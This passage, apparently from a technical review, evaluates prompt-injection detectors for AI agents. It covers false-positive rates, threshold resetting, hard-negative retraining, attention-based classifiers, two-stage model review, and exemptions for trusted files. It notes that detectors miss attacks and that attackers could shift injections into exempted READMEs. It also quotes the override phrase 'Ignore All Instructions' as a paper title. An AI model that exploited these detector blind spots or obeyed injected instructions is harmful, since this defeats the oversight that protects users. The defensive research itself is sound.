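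An operator who starts screening a new kind of text usually has plenty of it but no labels. One option is to choose the threshold that flags a fixed share of the new text. If $a$ is the share flagged, then

$$a = \pi R + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}.$$

When attacks are much rarer than flags, $a$ is close to the FPR. If one text in 1,000 is an attack and the threshold flags 1% of texts, the FPR must be between 0.9% and 1.0%. The method fails when attacks are common. If 2% of texts are attacks and the operator flags only 1%, even a perfect detector will miss half of them.

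In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on agent sessions from four domains, such as email and banking, and tested them on a fifth domain with entirely new tools. For the detector with the AUROC of 0.879, the original threshold gave an FPR of 50–72% in the new domains, compared with 19% on familiar data. They then used 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain to choose a threshold that restored the original alert rate. This lowered the average FPR to 22–31%, still above the 19% on familiar data.

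The same procedure worked poorly for a small neural network that processes the sequence of tool calls. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its recall after the reset was 12–27%, down from 68% on familiar data. The network ranked sessions less accurately in the new domains, where its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.64–0.74. Resetting the threshold controlled how many sessions it flagged, but many of the highest scores now belonged to benign sessions.

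The same threshold can also flag too much harmless text in one domain and miss too many attacks in another. Abbasi and colleagues tested another detector that represents the full text of each step. Its FPR rose from 0.1% to 4.9% in coding sessions, while its recall fell from 80% to 35% in banking. Operators could notice the excess flags in coding sessions from the alert rate alone, but they could easily mistake a low alert rate in banking for a good sign. They need some labelled or planted attacks to notice lost recall.

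### Which detector is best depends on the FPR allowed

A team that compares detectors at one FPR may choose the wrong detector for use at a different FPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, published in May 2026, compares several detectors by macro-F1 and by recall at fixed FPRs. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts. In the table, "RoBERTa with rules" combines RoBERTa, another encoder, with a score from hand-written rules. Each figure is an average over three training splits.

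| Test set | Detector | Macro-F1 | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | RoBERTa with rules | 0.954 | 56% | 96% |
| Similar to training data | DeBERTa | 0.935 | 74% | 94% |
| New harmful and benign prompts | RoBERTa with rules | 0.750 | 46% | 59% |
| New harmful and benign prompts | DeBERTa | 0.753 | 34% | 52% |

On familiar data, RoBERTa with rules has better macro-F1 and slightly better recall at a 5% FPR, but DeBERTa catches far more attacks at a 1% FPR. The 1% result is fragile because each of these test sets had only 40 benign prompts. At that size, a 1% FPR allows no false alarms, so one high-scoring benign prompt could reverse the ranking. The other test set had 384 benign prompts and is stronger evidence. There, DeBERTa has marginally better macro-F1, but its recall at a 1% FPR is 12 percentage points lower.

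The best detector also depends on the text. On a set that combined attacks with NotInject's benign sentences, a simple word-frequency model had the best macro-F1, at 0.81. The second version of ProtectAI's detector caught none of that set's attacks at a 1% FPR and 0.3% of them at a 5% FPR. But on a more conventional set of injections, it had the highest recall of the models compared at both rates. Testing it only on conventional injections would not reveal its failure on trigger words.

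### How many benign texts a check requires

By the rule of three, 300 benign texts without a false alarm support an FPR below 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. Many good detectors will fail a test this small, because a detector whose true FPR is half the limit has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms. A larger sample can include a few false alarms and still support the same limit with 95% confidence.

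| False alarms allowed | Texts to show an FPR below 1% | Texts to show an FPR below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true FPR is half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | 1,950 | 19,500 | 82% |

If an operator chooses a threshold that only 5 of 1,050 benign texts exceed, the true false positive rate on such text is below 1% with about 95% confidence. If the operator allows the full 1%, or about 10 texts, the true rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it.

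These counts assume independent texts. Suppose a sample takes ten files from each project, and the correlation between errors in the same project is 0.2. The sample must then be larger by a factor of

$$1 + (10-1) \times 0.2 = 2.8,$$

so 300 files become 840. Taking one file from each project avoids the problem.

Each kind of text needs its own sample, because a good result on READMEs is weak evidence of a good result on security articles. To test five kinds of text, an operator would need about 10,000 benign texts in total for a 1% FPR limit, or 100,000 for a 0.1% limit. Samples of this size give a detector whose true FPR is half the limit an 82% chance of passing each check. Where attacks are rare, much of this text can be unlabelled, because the share flagged is close to the FPR and a person only has to examine the flagged texts to identify real attacks among them.

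It may be hard to find 20,000 independent security articles that quote attacks, though 20,000 READMEs are easy to find. Corll's test used 2,386 security documents, more than PIDS-Bench has. That is enough to check an FPR limit of 1%, but even zero false positives would not quite establish an FPR below 0.1%.

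## Ways to reduce false positives

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but makes it miss more attacks. To reduce false positives without missing more attacks, developers have to improve how the detector ranks texts, by retraining it or giving it information beyond the text itself. Operators can also have a stronger model check flagged texts, or respond to flags in a way that makes each false positive less harmful.

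### Retraining on suspicious words

Li and Liu designed PIGuard's training to correct a bias towards trigger words without first having to guess the words. They began by training a detector on 20 public datasets and 435 generated injections in 17 formats, including email, JSON and HTML. They then took three further steps:

1. They ran the detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or fragment can't be an injection, so any token it flagged revealed a bias.
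2. GPT-4o-mini wrote benign sentences around random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, and a language model checked the sentences for harmful content.
3. They added the sentences to the training data and trained a new detector from scratch.

They generated 1,000 sentences. The final training set contains 762 such sentences, probably because the check removed the rest. The table shows the effect of each stage, with false-positive rates (FPRs) calculated from the published accuracies.

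| Training | FPR, NotInject | FPR, other benign prompts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus injections in 17 formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Plus benign sentences, by fine-tuning the existing detector | 31.9% | 17.9% | about 75% |
| Plus benign sentences, by training from scratch | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Training from scratch cut the FPR on NotInject by almost two thirds and slightly raised recall. Fine-tuning the existing detector on the same sentences helped much less. The gain was also smaller on hard negatives that Li and Liu did not build from trigger words, where the FPR fell from 12.1% to 8.9%.

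"Mitigating Over-defense for Free" reduces false positives, but adding more benign sentences eventually makes the detector miss more attacks. With 500 generated sentences, the detector had a false positive rate of 25.4% on NotInject and a recall of 80.6%. With 2,000, the false positive rate was 7.4% and recall was 71.1%.

PIGuard still flagged about a quarter of the README segments in Liu's test, mostly because of markup. Checking tokens one at a time can't reveal a bias towards a layout, such as a table full of links. The generated injections may have contributed to this bias, since they included HTML and Markdown attacks with no matching benign files, but nobody has tested that explanation.

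### Hard negatives that don't carry over

Shire and Kim added 419 hard negatives (benign prompts with security-related language) to their training data and retrained both their encoders five times. None of the added prompts appeared in the test sets. The table compares average results at a threshold of 0.5.

| Measure | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
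| FPR, security texts written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| FPR, security texts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1, ordinary test set | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1, medical, legal, financial and code texts | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

On the public texts, the DeBERTa detector barely changed, and DistilBERT's improvement varied so much between training runs that it could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Both detectors also became slightly worse on specialised subjects. A developer who tested only the written texts would miss these results and think the problem was solved.

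The improvement on the written texts came from retraining the detectors, not from changing the threshold. When Shire and Kim ran the original detectors at the thresholds chosen for the retrained ones, the overall FPR on security texts stayed near its old level. They also tried pools of 100, 200 and 300 hard negatives, and the FPR on public texts showed no consistent trend as the pool grew. The retrained detectors seem to have learned to recognise a particular style of security prompt rather than to distinguish discussing an attack from making one.

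This experiment doesn't show that hard negatives in general fail on real text. Shire and Kim did not try hard negatives from the public collections, and their largest pool was only about 1.5% of the size of the training set. Fomin's results give some reason for optimism, because training on Enron emails greatly reduced a probe's false positives on other Enron emails. The best test would be to train on security prompts from one public collection and measure the FPR on another, because fixing the errors on LMSYS prompts might not fix them on other sources.

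*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* tested a detector on 113 held-out NotInject sentences. The detector flagged 6 of them when trained without NotInject and none when trained on the rest of NotInject. Its average F1 score rose from 0.038 to 0.451. Raising the threshold was a poor substitute, since one of the paper's detectors caught only 36.9% of BIPIA's attacks when its threshold was set to bring the false positive rate on NotInject down to about 5%. But all of NotInject comes from the same language model and word list, so success on the held-out sentences is again weak evidence about READMEs or security articles.

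Kale and Vishwanath chose hard negatives that match the attacks more closely. For each specially formatted attack in their training data, they added the same tool output without the injection, and a harmless request with the same position and formatting. They also added the attacker's task as plain text, labelled as an attack. Formatting and position no longer reveal the label, so a classifier has to rely more on what the text asks for. A developer could apply this to READMEs by pairing each injected file with its clean original and with a version that has a harmless instruction in the same place.

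### A detector for each application

Kholkar and Ahuja trained a separate version of CaptureGuard for each of three assistants, covering Python programming, films and shares. Each version is a DeBERTa model trained on the public datasets used for PIGuard, plus generated attacks and benign prompts for its subject. This requires few real examples, because GPT-4o expanded 30 training questions for each subject into 100, which began the generated prompts.

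| Assistant | FPR, ProtectAI v2 | FPR, CaptureGuard | Attacks missed, CaptureGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 27.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Films | 43.3% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Shares | 48.8% | 0% | 0.2% |

These results are probably close to the best case, because the same pipeline produced the training and test prompts. On outside benchmarks, CaptureGuard wrongly flagged more of NotInject than PIGuard did, as described earlier, and caught fewer of BIPIA's injections (55%, compared with 68%). Training by application may still be worthwhile for a narrow assistant whose developer can collect real prompts for testing. It is harder to justify for a coding agent, which may open a legal licence, a security advisory and a database record during one task.

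### Giving a model the user's request

More training can't help when the same text is benign in one situation and hostile in another. The detector then needs the user's request or the source of the text as input. Source labels greatly reduced Sheltron's false positives on tool output, as described earlier, but the evidence that including the user's request helps is less clear.

Liu gave two language-model judges the user's request along with each tool output. The table shows their results on AgentDojo outputs alongside those of two encoders that received only the tool output.

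| Detector | FPR at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, 7 billion parameters | 6.7% | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| Llama judge, 8 billion parameters | 11.8% | 87.0% | 55.3% |
| PIGuard | 20.0% | 73.1% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.0% | 58.6% | 0.5% |

Both judges are clearly better than these encoders, but at the default threshold they still produce too many false positives for many agents. On τ-bench they would block 9.0% and 9.6% of harmless tasks. The Llama judge's recall at a 1% FPR is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%, because a few high-scoring benign outputs determine the threshold.

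Liu did not test the judges without the request, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. The judges may do better simply because they are much larger. Horizon-Labs' small detector caught a larger share of the same injections at a 1% FPR without receiving the request.

A judge's results also depend on the question it is given. Liu's prompt asked about unrequested actions and told the judge not to flag ordinary requests between people. The Qwen judge caught 61–69% of BIPIA's code attacks, but only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. A broader question might catch more of these injections, but it is unknown how many false positives it would add.

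Extra context only helps a detector that has been trained to use it. Liu did compare Sheltron's results with and without the request. Adding it caused the extra false positives described earlier, enough to block 85.0% of harmless tasks on τ-bench. It also lowered recall at a 1% FPR on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0%, although AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91.

### Checking whether an instruction fits the task

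AlignSentinel, by Jia and colleagues, trains a classifier to compare the text with the task. The classifier takes its input from a language model's attention weights and sorts text into the three classes described earlier (an instruction that conflicts with the task, one that fits it, or no relevant instruction).

Suppose an agent has a user request $s$ and a tool output $x$. For token $i$ of the output and token $j$ of the request, AlignSentinel collects the attention values from every layer and attention head into a vector $\mathbf{z}_{ij}$. The simpler version averages these vectors over all pairs of tokens,

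$$\bar{\mathbf{z}} = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbf{z}_{ij},$$

and a small neural network assigns the average to one of the three classes. The other version processes each vector with an encoder before averaging, which preserves more detail about individual pairs. The approach works because tokens in conflicting instructions tend to draw less on the user's request.

Jia and colleagues generated a benchmark covering eight subjects, with ten agents per subject, and tested on agents that were not in the training data. For injections in tool output, both versions of the detector had an FPR of at most 1% in every subject and missed at most 1% of attacks. On a separate rule-following benchmark with the Qwen3-8B model, the simpler version had an FPR of 8% and missed 14% of attacks, while the version with the encoder had an FPR of 3% and missed 4%.

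Some of AlignSentinel's success on tool output may come from its training data rather than its attention features. A rival classifier was trained on the same data, with legitimate instructions labelled as benign, and had an FPR of 0–3% on tool output, although it missed up to 17% of attacks. This suggests that including legitimate instructions in the benign data may prevent many false positives. The attention features seem more valuable for direct injections, where the rival's FPR reached 25% in one subject and AlignSentinel's never exceeded 1%.

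AlignSentinel needs access to a model's internal attention values, so an operator who can use a model only through a company's interface would have to run a second, open model. The published tests also used tool output written by GPT-4o, not real documentation. And the user's request isn't enough to decide every case, such as the earlier example of a setup script that a stranger has changed.

### Sending flags to a second model

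A stronger model would cost too much to run on every text, but it can check the few that a cheap detector flags. The application then acts only if both flag the text. If the first stage has recall $R_1$ and false-positive rate $f_1$, the combined rates are

$$R = R_1 R_{2|1}, \qquad f = f_1 f_{2|1},$$

where $R_{2|1}$ and $f_{2|1}$ are the second model's rates on texts that the first stage flagged. The second model can't recover attacks that the first stage missed, so the first stage should have a low threshold.

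Suppose each stage of a two-stage detector has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and 100 of 100,000 texts are attacks. The first stage catches 90 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms. If the second stage's errors are independent of the first's, it also flags 81 of those attacks and about 250 of the false alarms, so precision rises from 1.8% to 24%.

Errors are rarely independent, since a security article that misleads one model may well mislead another. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, uses a parameter $\rho$ for how often the second stage simply repeats the first stage's behaviour. If it repeats the first stage's flag with probability $\rho$ and otherwise judges independently, then

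$$R_{2|1} = \rho + (1-\rho)R_2, \qquad f_{2|1} = \rho + (1-\rho)f_2.$$

| $\rho$ | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 83 | 1,199 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 2,622 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

If the two models share even a modest portion of their false positives, most of the gain in precision is lost. An operator should therefore measure the second model's FPR on benign texts that the first stage flagged, because its FPR on ordinary text will probably be lower. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model can amount to one detector with extra delay. Different kinds of model may share fewer errors. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that two families of classifier had only 23% of their errors in common.

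The best evidence for staged review comes from legal contracts, which are full of instructions. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven small detectors on 683 commercial contracts. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 61% of the contracts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged only 1%, but it caught less than a quarter of the injections at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers then tried two of Anthropic's Claude models, with a prompt that asked about an instruction's target and effect. The cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, screened the text, and the stronger Opus 4.8 checked whatever Haiku flagged.

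The hardest benign case was a clause telling AI reviewers to include the contract's effective date in their summaries. Haiku alone flagged it in 80% of contracts, while the two-stage system never flagged it. The two-stage system also raised no false alarms on unaltered contracts, kept Haiku's 90% recall and cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything. Acting only on Haiku's flags with at least 95% confidence worked less well. The harmless clause was still flagged 65% of the time, and recall fell to 84%.

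Both models come from the same family, so a difference in capability can apparently be enough to avoid some shared errors. But the harmless clause was a single sentence inserted into 60 contracts. Haiku's false-positive rates on the two contract collections, 1.67% and 5.00%, match one and three errors out of 60, but not a whole number of errors in either full collection. If the two-stage system's 0% also comes from 60 contracts, its true rate could be as high as 5%.

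Some systems send only uncertain cases to the second model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds and sends texts that score between them to a prompted language model. The pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* passes on texts that score within 0.15 of the decision boundary. This saves money but would correct few false positives on security writing, because most of those that Shire and Kim examined had very high scores. To correct them, the second model has to check the highest-scoring texts too.

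Having models debate a prompt isn't a clear improvement either. In *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), one model argues that a prompt is benign, another argues that it is an injection, and a third decides. The system had a lower false positive rate than a single language-model judge but was generally worse at detecting injections. Raising the single judge's threshold might produce a similar tradeoff.

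A person can be the last stage if few enough flags remain. At two minutes per flag, checking the first stage's 5,085 flags in the example would take about 170 hours, while checking the 331 that remain after two independent stages would take about 11 hours. Reviewers need to see the surrounding file and its history, as they did in the GitHub census. They can still miss attacks, as participants did in Kao and colleagues' README study.

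### Responding to a flag without blocking

Some false positives will remain, and their cost depends on what the application does next.

| Response | Cost of a false positive | Protection if the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Block the text | The task may fail | The agent never receives the injection |
| Remove the flagged passage | The text may lose a quotation or a necessary step | Good if the removal covers the whole injection |
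| Warn the agent | The agent may ignore useful instructions | Depends on how well the agent resists injections |
| Ask the user | The task waits for an answer | Depends on the user's attention and knowledge |

Removing a passage seems less disruptive than blocking a whole file. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that a sanitizer for tool output stopped most attacks, even from a stronger attacker. But the damage from a false positive can be harder to notice when only a passage is missing. A summary of a security article might omit its main example, or an agent might follow an installation guide with one step missing. The application should at least tell the user that it removed something. If the output is only one line, such as the password confirmation that PIGuard flagged, removing it is the same as blocking it.

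Asking the user works best when questions are rare. Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a lawyer instead of blocking a contract, but warn that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue, which makes people less careful about each alert. An agent that needs constant supervision is also much less useful. One compromise is to let the agent keep reading and ask only before it sends money, shares data or runs a command.

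An application can also choose a response according to the probability of an attack. Suppose that blocking a benign text costs 1, warning about one costs 0.05, and a successful attack costs 100. Suppose also that blocking always stops an attack and a warning stops half of them. If $p$ is the probability of an attack, the expected costs are

$$\text{pass: } 100p, \qquad \text{warn: } 0.05(1-p) + 50p, \qquad \text{block: } 1-p.$$

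Passing the text has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is below 0.1%, warning has the lowest between 0.1% and 1.9%, and blocking has the lowest above 1.9%. Without the warning option, the application would block everything above 1.0%, so the warning keeps benign texts between 1.0% and 1.9% from being blocked and adds some protection between 0.1% and 1.0%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation requires calibrated probabilities, which current detectors don't provide for security writing.

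### Exempting trusted text

The quickest way to stop false positives on READMEs is to exempt them from scanning, but this also reduces recall on them to zero. Suppose READMEs make up 20% of benign texts and have an FPR of 10%, while everything else has an FPR of 1%. Exempting them lowers the overall FPR from 2.8% to 0.8%. If they contain 5% of attacks and the detector catches 80% of attacks of every kind, overall recall falls only from 80% to 76%. But attackers can respond by putting more attacks in READMEs. If half of all attacks were there, recall would fall to 40%.

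Exempting a trusted repository has the same weakness, because strangers can add text through issues and pull requests, and attackers can steal a maintainer's account. The owners are not always trustworthy either, as the census showed. File types are an even worse basis for trust, because whoever writes the text can usually choose the type.

A narrower exemption is safer. For example, an operator has little reason to scan its own system prompts if only its staff can change them. For other files, a reviewer can approve one exact version, and the application can store its cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if the file does. The application then skips that version and scans any later one. This prevents repeated false alarms on the same test fixture or installation guide, but the approval covers only the file the reviewer checked. If the guide tells an agent to run a script, the reviewer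 should check and approve the script too.
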